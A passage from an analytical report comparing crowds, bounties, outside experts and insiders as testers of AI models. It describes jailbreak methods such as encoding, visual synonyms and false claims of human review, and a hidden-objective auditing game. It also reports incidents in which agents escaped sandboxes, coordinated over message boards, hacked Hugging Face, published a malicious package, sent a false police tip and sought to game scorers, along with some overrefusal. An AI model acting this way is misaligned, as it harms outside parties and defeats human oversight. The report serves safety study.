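Participants in the second event had to provide stronger evidence. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter meant to block harmful requests and answers. To earn a bounty, they had to show that the system departed from its documentation, which stated its purpose and performance. Judges considered whether each flaw was important, supported by the evidence, and inconsistent with the documentation.

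One successful jailbreak seldom meets this standard. If the filter's documented miss rate for harmful requests is 10%, a single success proves nothing, because one request in ten should get through anyway. But if a participant sends 20 requests of one type and 8 get through, a 10% miss rate would produce that many successes less than once in a thousand times. The organisers logged every prompt, so participants couldn't hide the attempts that failed.

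Participants sent 200 reports over two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The judges returned most reports at the first check, usually because a report showed just one example of a known kind of failure. To keep people from giving up, the judges began paying $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for systematic flaws. Participants then sent so many single jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day.

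One participant, a security engineer, first submitted single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. After talking with them several times, he produced more systematic evidence and won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus. He received $2,350 in total, so he must also have won seven of the $50 awards. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small payments.

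Another participant, a policy researcher who had also tested neural networks, read the documentation more broadly. It implied that OLMo was suitable for giving legal advice, and the researcher showed that the model readily gave it, sometimes with invented facts. The Allen Institute changed the documentation to rule out this use. The security engineer had looked for ways past the filter, while the policy researcher asked whether the model should do the task at all. Both worked under the same rules, so their different backgrounds plausibly explain the different findings, though two people can't establish a general pattern.

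Most participants took the same approach as the security engineer, and the great majority of reports concerned the filter. Many reflected one configuration choice: when WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a refusal directly, which made jailbreaks easier. If flaws are counted by the number of independent fixes they require, many of these reports could count as one flaw.

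The event did show that newcomers can learn to write useful reports. The organisers had built the chat interface as a warm-up and expected serious reports to come from people who wrote code, but most accepted reports relied on the chat interface. Farley's *GRT2 Review* describes joining soon after becoming interested in AI, and learning on the first day to generate more data and use simple maths to challenge the documentation's figures.

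That learning took a lot of the judges' time. They in effect ran a help desk, and volunteers helped participants improve rejected reports. McGregor and colleagues add that they could judge every report partly because the hackers had similar experience. A more varied crowd would have sent reports about medicine, law or unfamiliar cultures, and a developer would need experts in those subjects to check them.

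### Bias bounties and regional languages

A bias bounty pays outsiders for evidence that a system treats groups of people differently. Twitter ran an early one in 2021, with a top prize of $3,500, on the algorithm that chose which part of a photo to show in a preview. The winner generated artificial faces, altered them step by step, and found that the algorithm favoured those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another prizewinner found that it favoured Latin script over Arabic script. This second finding took less technical skill than the first, since it mainly required somebody to think of testing Arabic.

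Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) used a similar approach for language models in late 2024. More than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* (2025) reports that they got offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages. IMDA argued that most AI testing focuses too much on the West. Even skilled testers who speak only English would have had little chance of noticing the failures in other languages.

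IMDA's second challenge, in January 2026, tested for leaks of secret data rather than bias, but it compared languages more directly. More than 80 invited testers from 14 countries attacked the same seven applications in English and in a regional language (IMDA, *Challenge Report*, 2026).

| Method of attack | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent in the wording | 48% | 59% |
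| Altering or encoding characters | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority or manners | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as another task | 46% | 47% |

The same people did both halves, so differences in skill can't explain these gaps, although practice in one half could have helped in the other. Encoded text was much more effective in the regional languages. Appeals to authority and manners were less effective there, which is surprising if local knowledge mainly helps attackers exploit local customs. The regional figures are averages over countries, so a country with few attempts counts as much as one with many.

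Weaknesses also varied between the regional languages. Vietnamese testers solved the easy challenges within half an hour, then tried Vietnamese prompts on applications in other languages, such as Malay, with much less success. A developer that tests in one Asian language therefore can't assume it has covered the others.

These testers included linguists and sociologists as well as security specialists, and all had training in how to attack the applications. The challenge is evidence for recruiting people who know the language, but not for recruiting people without technical skill.

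### Assigned targets and matched judges

The crowds described so far mostly chose what to attack, but Google DeepMind tried assigning targets. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a model. Software wrote the instructions for each conversation by combining random settings. One might call for a highly adversarial attempt to make the model produce a stereotype about Asian women, and another for a gentle attempt to get dangerous medical advice. Participants chose the topic themselves. Google DeepMind paid them by the hour, so they had no reason to rush.

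Weidinger and colleagues compared a sample of these conversations with samples from Anthropic's crowdworkers and DEF CON 2023, and with conversations that ordinary users of a commercial system had flagged as undesirable. Software sorted all four samples into 20 topics.

| | Anthropic's crowdworkers | DEF CON 2023 | STAR | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |
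| Largest topic | Help with malicious acts (21%) | Refusals and AI training (18%) | Gender and race bias (25%) | Advice and recommendations (30%) |
| Second | Creative writing and sexual content (16%) | Personal and financial data (13%) | Racism (16%) | Software and image analysis (13%) |
| Third | Crime (15%) | Passwords and account security (12%) | Medicine and wellness (14%) | Refusals and AI training (11%) |
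| Share of the three | 52% | 43% | 56% | 55% |

STAR's conversations were no more varied than the others by this measure. Their three largest topics took up a slightly larger share than those of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who could choose topics almost freely. But STAR's largest topics were the ones the researchers had chosen to test. Within them, the attacks covered most combinations of race and gender fairly evenly, except where the researchers couldn't recruit enough people. This let them find that the model produced stereotypes about women of colour more readily than about white men, a pattern that separate tests for race and gender would not have revealed.

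The last column is the best available evidence of what ordinary users notice. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations they flagged, but no more than about 1% of any red-teaming sample. Software and image analysis made up another 13%, but almost none of the other samples. Users apparently report problems with the tasks they use a model for, and the three exercises largely missed those tasks.

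Some of the gap comes from the set-up. For example, STAR's participants couldn't upload files, and a flagged answer may have been unhelpful but not dangerous. Users' reports also arrive only after a failure has affected someone. Still, a developer that relied on red teaming alone would have missed most of what annoyed its users, and reading complaints costs far less than running an event.

STAR also changed who judged the results. When an attack targeted a demographic group, two members of that group normally rated the answer. If they disagreed strongly, a third person read their reasons and gave another rating. The researchers also collected ratings from people outside the group to measure the effect of this matching.

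Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rules in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper's table gives 39%, though its text gives 30%. For hate speech alone, the figures were 50% and 41%. The gap for stereotypes was only three points and could easily be due to chance.

Members were also more likely to object to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders were more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. So members weren't just applying a stricter version of the same standard. Weidinger and colleagues give more weight to members' views because members are the people the answers could hurt. This is a judgment about whose opinion should count, and members' higher rate of objection doesn't by itself show that they were more accurate.

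Attackers didn't clearly do better when they targeted the model's treatment of their own group. They got it to break the assigned rule 26% of the time, compared with 29% for other attackers, a difference that could be chance. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more by recruiting judges rather than attackers from affected groups, though STAR's participants spent about as long judging (1,622 hours) as attacking (1,614 hours).

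### Do crowds leave the hard risks untested?

Feffer and colleagues warned in 2024 that crowds short on time stick to easy harms. Their evidence came mainly from Anthropic's crowdworkers and DEF CON 2023. The DEF CON figures partly support this warning. Participants held 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number but only 191 about whether the model treated a minority group inconsistently. The second task required them to collect answers about two groups and demonstrate the difference, which is a lot to do in a 50-minute slot. But ease can't fully explain the counts, because legal misinformation had a success rate of 45%, about average, yet attracted only 435 conversations. Some tasks were probably more fun. Conversation counts also overstate the popularity of hard tasks, because people need more attempts to complete them.

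Assigning targets, as STAR did, prevents people from all choosing the same easy one. But it only works for risks the developer has already thought of, and it doesn't give people the knowledge to carry out their assignments. Ganguli and colleagues couldn't tell whether their crowdworkers could recognise accurate instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine. More time helps with some tasks, as the security engineer's progress over two days showed, but a novice couldn't learn chemistry in two days.

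Experts also have blind spots. Gillespie and colleagues note that the more than 50 outside experts who helped OpenAI test GPT-4 came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that handles abuse on online platforms. A developer that replaced its crowd with such a group would find harder problems in those areas but might learn little about medicine or regional languages.

The organisers of DEF CON 2023 also argue that having many testers helps to separate widespread failures from rare ones. If 100 people ask about their legal rights in their own words and 40 get a false answer, the developer knows that many users will too. An expert who finds one false answer can't establish this. The argument fails if the 100 people copy one template.

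### How instructions can look like differences between people

Differences in what people found may reflect what organisers asked them to do. In the samples that Weidinger and colleagues compared, mathematics accounted for 359 of the 3,883 DEF CON conversations, but only seven of Anthropic's and one of STAR's. One of the 21 tasks at DEF CON was to make the model get a calculation wrong, and that task made up about 10% of all conversations at the event, almost the same share as in the sample.

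Much of what crowdworkers and event visitors find may reflect the tasks they were given. DEF CON participants sought personal data and passwords, and the most popular task was to extract a credit card number. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to make the model say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and they mostly did. STAR assigned race and gender, and these became its largest topics.

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) investigated how much instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined each kind of harm, some gave worked examples, and some did neither. Many publications didn't report their instructions.

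They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which only the instructions changed. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for people, including those for Anthropic's crowdworkers, and had a language model rewrite each for three areas of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI model wrote 100 attacks for each version, and the researchers tried each one on five target models. Another model judged the answers. After technical failures, 20,812 results were usable.

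| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in more detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without definitions of harm / with definitions | 18.7% / 15.1% |

If a developer gave contractors instructions with examples and gave a crowd instructions without them, the contractors would, on these figures, succeed about 50% more often (21.7% against 14.4%) even if both groups were equally skilled. A reader who saw only the success rates would naturally credit the contractors' expertise.

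The size of that gap is uncertain. Within each set of instructions, either all versions had examples or none did, so the comparison is between a few organisations' instructions, which also differed in other ways. The evidence on naming the harm is stronger because the researchers varied it deliberately. The overall effect was small, but naming a specific harm made attacks more successful for psychological harms and less successful for physical ones. On the largest target model, success at eliciting physical harm fell from 14% to 5% when the instructions went from naming the general area to asking for a way to make a particular poison, because the model could recognise the attacks more easily.

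All the attackers in this experiment were AI models. The main patterns remained when Feffer and colleagues repeated it with a stronger attacker, so they aren't specific to one model. People might still respond differently. A bored crowdworker may skip long instructions, and an expert may ignore examples that seem naive. Money also influences people, as the rush for $50 awards at DEF CON 2024 showed. The researchers say simulations can't replace studies of human testers, and nobody has yet run the same experiment with people.

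A developer could test whether differences in findings come from the testers or their instructions by writing two sets of instructions and giving each to half of its contractors and half of its crowd. If the contractors found more under both sets, that would be evidence of greater skill. If testers in both groups mostly found what their instructions described, the developer could improve its results by rewriting the instructions, which costs much less than hiring different people.

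## What inside access and vetted experts add

Unequal access can distort a comparison as much as unequal instructions. If employees find a failure that outsiders missed, they may be better testers or may have read a log that outsiders never saw. To tell which, a developer would have to give similar people different access or different people the same access, and few tests do either.

### The auditing game

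*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt to vary access, a game in which the researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to identify it.

The aim concerned reward models, programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to satisfy most of these preferences. It started to satisfy the others too, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of satisfying reward models rather than separate habits.

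| Teams | Access | Time allowed | Found the hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Model weights and training data | Three days | All three |
| One | Conversation with the model only | Three days | No |

The winning teams' methods included searching the training data, questioning the model, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret.

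The result fits the idea that access matters, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance it would be the team with the least access. Six teams would have given much stronger evidence if three had inside access and only those three succeeded, because the chance of that split by luck would be one in 20.

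The game also can't show which kind of access helped, because the winners had both the weights and the data. The data may have been unusually useful, since some documents openly described the preferences the model had learned to satisfy. If a real model picked up an unwanted aim from millions of graded answers, there might be no document that states it.

*AuditBench* (2026) scales up the game and uses AI auditors. Its 56 models cover 14 hidden behaviours, each instilled in two ways and with two levels of adversarial training. An AI agent questions a model over several turns, using the auditing tools researchers have given it, and then guesses the behaviour. Unlike in human trials, the auditor stays the same while the tools change, so any difference in success should come from the tools.

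The agent did best with black-box tools, which need no inside access because they work only with a model's inputs and outputs. The agent's poor use of other tools may be part of the reason. The researchers found that it sometimes failed to make good use of a tool even when the tool produced an accurate hypothesis about the hidden behaviour. A human specialist might get more out of the same tool, so the result is only weak evidence against giving people inside access. It more strongly suggests that access helps little when the tester doesn't know how to use it.

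### What OpenAI's outside experts found

OpenAI has hired outside experts to test its major models since 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, give several examples of what they found:

- GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice.
- Testers got around DALL-E's block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", words for harmless things that look similar.
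- GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in variants of Base64, a common way of encoding data.
- Red teamers found gaps in DALL-E 3's defences against misleading images and images of self-harm.

Some of these discoveries seem to have depended more on early access than on expertise. Anyone who talked to GPT-4o for long enough might have heard it copy their voice, but only people with early access could report it in time for OpenAI to fix it before release. Other tasks need experts. OpenAI asked scientists to assess how well its o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments, which a novice couldn't have judged.

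Ahmad and colleagues, who all worked for OpenAI, don't count the findings or say which ones employees had already noticed. Their examples show that outside experts find real problems, but not how many problems staff would have missed without them.

They do explain why OpenAI gives testers different versions of a model:

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Early signs of what the model can do | Hard to use, and may not show the model's full abilities |
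| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses when it should | Less safe than the version the public will get |
| Before release, with safeguards on the model and the system | Whether the surrounding filters work | May lack the monitoring and enforcement of the finished product |
| After release | How the complete product behaves | Users already have it |

Whether earlier access is better depends on what the tester is looking for. A tester who spends a week jailbreaking an unfinished model may report attacks that the next round of training would have stopped. But an early version without safeguards is more useful for measuring what the model knows about biology.

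OpenAI's employees usually decide first what to test, because they have seen the early results. The experts can add to the list, and OpenAI sometimes lets them explore freely. But when it assigns specific areas, the experts may inherit the staff's blind spots. The experts can also have interests of their own, and Ahmad and colleagues point out that early access to a model may give testers an unfair advantage in research or business.

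### Named testers and government institutes

When a developer credits a finding to a named tester, readers can see what an outsider contributed. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had examined an early version. Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived so readily that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even to employees. Apollo could give this advice only because it had access before the release. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem in the final model.

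Later that year, Anthropic (2025) published a risk report arguing that its models were unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. The report included a separate evaluation by Apollo. Evaluations credited to a named outside group are useful evidence, though the developer chooses whom to invite.

The American and British government institutes have had more access than most contractors. In September 2025, OpenAI said the UK's AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said that month that it had given the institutes versions of its models with and without safeguards, details of how its filters worked, and the scores the filters gave to attacks.

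The institutes found that one early filter let content through if the text falsely claimed a human had reviewed it. They also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded the conversation to hide it from the filters. Anthropic said the jailbreak led it to redesign its safeguards instead of patching the single attack.

It is hard to say how much of this success came from skill. A tester who sees that one change lowers a filter's score from 0.9 to 0.7 knows to keep going in that direction, even if the filter still blocks the attack. Most bounty hunters learn only that the filter blocked both attempts. Given the same scores, some of the people who tested Anthropic's filters for prizes might have found the same jailbreak. The institutes also had long relationships with the companies, which gave them time to learn how the filters worked.

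### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for problems such as sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily). The testers were as skilled as insiders but lacked an insider's access to the other company's logs and training data, so the exercise comes close to showing what expertise adds on its own.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs, among other things. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions on tests of factual accuracy. As a result, they made fewer false statements but were also less useful.

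Anyone who could use the models could have found these problems without inside access. The exercise was probably valuable because it used somebody else's tests. A company that worries most about false answers may not measure how often its model refuses to answer, and vice versa.

The results don't show what each developer had missed, because a company can know about a weakness and not publish it. Each company also has a motive to make the other look worse, but a harsh report could invite one in return or end the cooperation.

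### Failures found in Anthropic's logs

Employees have a clearer advantage when a failure leaves no trace that outsiders can recognise. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026).

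Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests of AI models and found three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems without permission. All the tests came from the same outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

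These incidents involved only six test runs. An outside expert given a random 1,000 of the 141,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one of the six. To find failures this rare, a tester needs either all the records or a good idea of where to look.

Anthropic had all the records but took about seven months to find a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its July search missed the incident because the AI agent doing the search overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found it in August only because it was gathering transcripts for review by METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

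Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't revealed the problem. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and couldn't be solved within its permitted scope. A test covers only situations that someone has thought to create. Logs also record situations that arise by accident, but someone has to search them for the right thing.

Some failures were much less severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, groups them into four kinds:

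- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the practical impact was minimal.

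In one case, outsiders might never have worked out what had happened. On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. The police could tell it was worthless, but they had no reason to suspect that it came from an AI company's test.

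Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event, a delay the police called unacceptable. It isn't clear how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed and how much passed while it investigated, but the people affected learned nothing during either period.

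### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face?

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. They were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. Instead, they used Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages, to exchange messages and get online. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except the date Hugging Face cut off access, which comes from METR.

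| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a file | Other agents, starting the next day |
| Around May 26 | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert | OpenAI's responders found the message board but said the test didn't need to stop |
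| July 5 | Artifactory had failed under heavy use | Responders found that someone had taken control of it, and shut it down |
| July 7–8 | Tests resumed, and agents built a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI, apparently |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cut off access on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
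| July 19–20 | Another alert led to an investigation | OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI's employees were the first to notice that something was wrong, but the company took 55 days from their first observation to connect its agents to an attack. Hugging Face noticed the attack within about two days of the break-in but couldn't tell who was behind it.

The two companies needed each other's information. On July 20, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials in its files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because the attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives much the same sequence, based on a talk by OpenAI.

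OpenAI's responders already knew about the message board in June but had not recognised that it was dangerous, so more access would not have helped them much. OpenAI says its incident response leaders still didn't appreciate the board's significance in early July, and that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. People who run such tests every day may come to treat odd behaviour by agents as a technical nuisance. An outsider who saw the same alert might have asked sooner why supposedly isolated agents were communicating with one another.

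However, an open crowd could not have found this failure, because outsiders had access to neither the model nor the setting involved. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the behaviour emerged from many agents working at once inside OpenAI's own systems.

### What METR learned inside OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI invited outsiders to examine its agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they saw and the terms of the visit.

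About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many had started looking for ways to cheat after receiving tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw.

METR and OpenAI studied the same events but emphasised different motives. OpenAI wrote that the agents thought Hugging Face might host material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. A developer could address the first motive by making solutions harder to reach, but that wouldn't stop agents that want to trick the scorer. The difference is modest, and OpenAI's report drew on METR's work, but the difference suggests that a second group of readers can add something even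 when the first has the same records.

What METR could learn depended heavily on which records it received. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. This made it hard to tell how many agents used the message board without joining the attack. METR raised the problem, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that used the board. METR says the extra data greatly improved its report.

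The work was also expensive. Three people had at most six days each, so they would have had to read about 70 transcripts per person per day, many of them millions of tokens long. They used AI agents instead, which took about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that METR didn't catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR trusts its findings less than it would those of a simpler investigation that people could do by hand.

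METR couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, so it could only read records of what had already happened. For their own incidents, Anthropic's staff restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw, which let them test whether its stated belief that it was in a simulation explained its actions. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

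### Conflicts of interest and control over publication

Those experiments overturned Anthropic's first explanation. In July, the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards thinking the targets were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic also concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

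The first explanation was more comfortable for Anthropic, since a wrongly configured test is easier to fix than a reckless model. Anthropic says it made the mistake because it rushed to disclose the incidents, which is plausible. It also deserves credit for the correction, because few people outside the company could have proved the first explanation wrong, but this meant the public had to rely on Anthropic to revise its own account.

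OpenAI's first account also left out important facts. As PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* relates it, OpenAI's security team discovered the unusual activity, Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems, and then the two teams connected. OpenAI's report five weeks later added that employees had seen the message board in May and June. The first account may reflect what the company knew at the time, but a reader who saw only that account would have thought OpenAI noticed the problem much sooner after it began than it did.

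An AI company can limit what outside investigators examine and publish. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for METR's investigation, which didn't cover how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change. METR therefore couldn't check the decision to let the test continue in June. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general terms of the visit. METR's private version had more than 100 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, of which OpenAI allowed 30 to be published. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes the removal.

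METR took no fee, but it still had reasons to be tactful. It says it knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Contractors that hope to be hired again are under similar pressure and seldom disclose it as openly.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It thinks independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, run the models involved and study the training data.

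Anthropic has agreed to some of this. Its contract with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. That should make it easier to find out whether the known incidents are part of a wider pattern, a question OpenAI's terms excluded.

This access still depends on the developer's consent. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped outsiders from running cybersecurity tests on unreleased models after its incidents. The pause was a reasonable precaution, because a partner's faulty set-up had let Claude reach the internet. Anthropic also paused its own tests of this kind, but its employees could keep searching the logs while outside testers had to wait.

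## Dividing a testing budget and setting payments

A bounty won't uncover a failure that only a developer's own logs record, so a developer dividing a testing budget has to consider who has access before deciding what to pay. For the many other failures that more than one group can find, the choice depends on what each group would find next, how much of it would be new, and how long the reports would take to check.

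### What the cases cost

| Failure and testers | Access needed | Cost per finding | Invalid or repeated | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website flaws, Pentagon's first crowd | Public websites | $1,090 per flaw | 88% of reports | HackerOne's fee plus staff time |
| Network flaws, ten hired professionals | Student-level account | $410 per flaw | 31% of reports | Researchers and university staff |
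| Hijacked AI agents, Gray Swan's late-2025 contest | Data the agent reads | $4.60 per success, or $105 per combination of model and scenario | 96% of successes, if each combination counts once | Automatic judges |
| Universal jailbreak, Anthropic's public demo | Conversation | $55,000 for one | Too few to say | Automatic grading |
| Stereotypes and hate speech, STAR | Conversation | Unknown | Unknown | One hour of judging per hour of attacking |
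| AI agents breaking out of tests, Anthropic's staff | Internal logs | Unknown | Too few to say | 481 million transcripts scanned |

These costs can't be used to rank the groups, because no two groups attacked the same target and each exercise counted findings differently. Differences in how findings are checked are more useful for planning. A program can detect that an agent has sent the wrong email, so a contest can handle hundreds of thousands of attempts. When people have to decide whether an answer is a stereotype, as in Weidinger and colleagues' exercise, judging can take half of the paid hours.

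A developer can also spend its money on the wrong kind of failure, since a search for universal jailbreaks can easily miss a narrow one, however long it lasts. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said outside testers in a bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. At the rate of Anthropic's 2025 demo, one per 3,700 hours, a 1,000-hour search would find nothing about 76% of the time. Days after the launch, the US government shut down access to the model over an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

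### Where the next dollar should go

A sensible rule is to spend the next dollar where it will find the most new flaws, weighted by severity. Average cost is a poor guide to this. Lin and colleagues' ten penetration testers cost about $410 per distinct flaw, but the tenth would have added only about four new flaws for $2,000, or roughly $510 each. A bounty that was finding equally serious new flaws for $450 each would have been a better use of that $2,000, even though $450 is more than the testers' average.

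An invented example shows how the rule divides a budget. A model has 60 shallow flaws and 20 deep ones, and its developer has two units of money to spend on testing. One unit spent on insiders finds each shallow flaw with probability 0.3 and each deep flaw with probability 0.2. For one unit spent on a crowd, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.02.

If all these chances are independent, an even split misses a given shallow flaw with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so it finds 60 × 0.72 = 43.2 of them on average. The same method gives the other figures. The last three columns add up the findings, counting each deep flaw as one, three or six shallow ones.

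| Plan | Shallow flaws found | Deep flaws found | Total if deep = 1 | Total if deep = 3 | Total if deep = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd only | 50.4 | 0.8 | 51.2 | 52.8 | 55.2 |
| Even split | 43.2 | 4.3 | 47.5 | 56.2 | 69.1 |
| Insiders only | 30.6 | 7.2 | 37.8 | 52.2 | 73.8 |

Moving one unit from the crowd to insiders loses 7.2 shallow flaws and gains about 3.5 deep ones, so it is worthwhile if a deep flaw counts for more than about 2 shallow ones. Moving the second unit as well loses 12.6 shallow flaws and gains about 2.9 deep ones, so it is worthwhile only if a deep flaw counts for more than about 4.4 shallow ones. Between those two values, the even split is best.

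If the developer can move money in any amount rather than only in whole units, splitting the budget between groups is best whenever a deep flaw counts for between about 1.4 and 6.3 shallow ones. The range is this wide because each group's first hours are its most productive.

Applying the rule one unit at a time can give a slightly lower score than planning the whole budget at once. If a deep flaw counts for 4.7 shallow ones, the crowd scores higher for the first unit (37.9 against 36.8 for insiders) and insiders then score higher for the second, for a total of 63.5. Spending both units on insiders would have scored 64.4. A developer that knows its whole budget in advance can avoid this loss, about 1.5% here, by comparing complete plans.

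### How much a deep flaw is worth

The best plan depends on how many shallow flaws a deep one is worth, and developers have only begun to agree on how to grade severity. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic published a draft framework for grading cyber jailbreaks, which it had developed with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and that its four measures include how much capability a jailbreak adds and how broad the gain is.

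A shared scale would help developers compare reports, but it only ranks flaws and can't show whether one at the top level is worth two or fifty in the middle. A developer's own payments can show how much more it values some flaws than others. At DEF CON 2024, the judges paid ten times as much for a systematic flaw as for an interesting single example. If a developer pays on a similar scale but spends nearly all its testing budget on a crowd that finds single examples, its spending is inconsistent with the values its bounties imply.

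Atefi and colleagues point out that a report's value depends on both the flaw's severity and whether attackers would have exploited it before another honest person reported it. A report is worth little if employees were about to find the flaw anyway, if no attacker would have found it, or if the software would have become obsolete before attackers exploited it.

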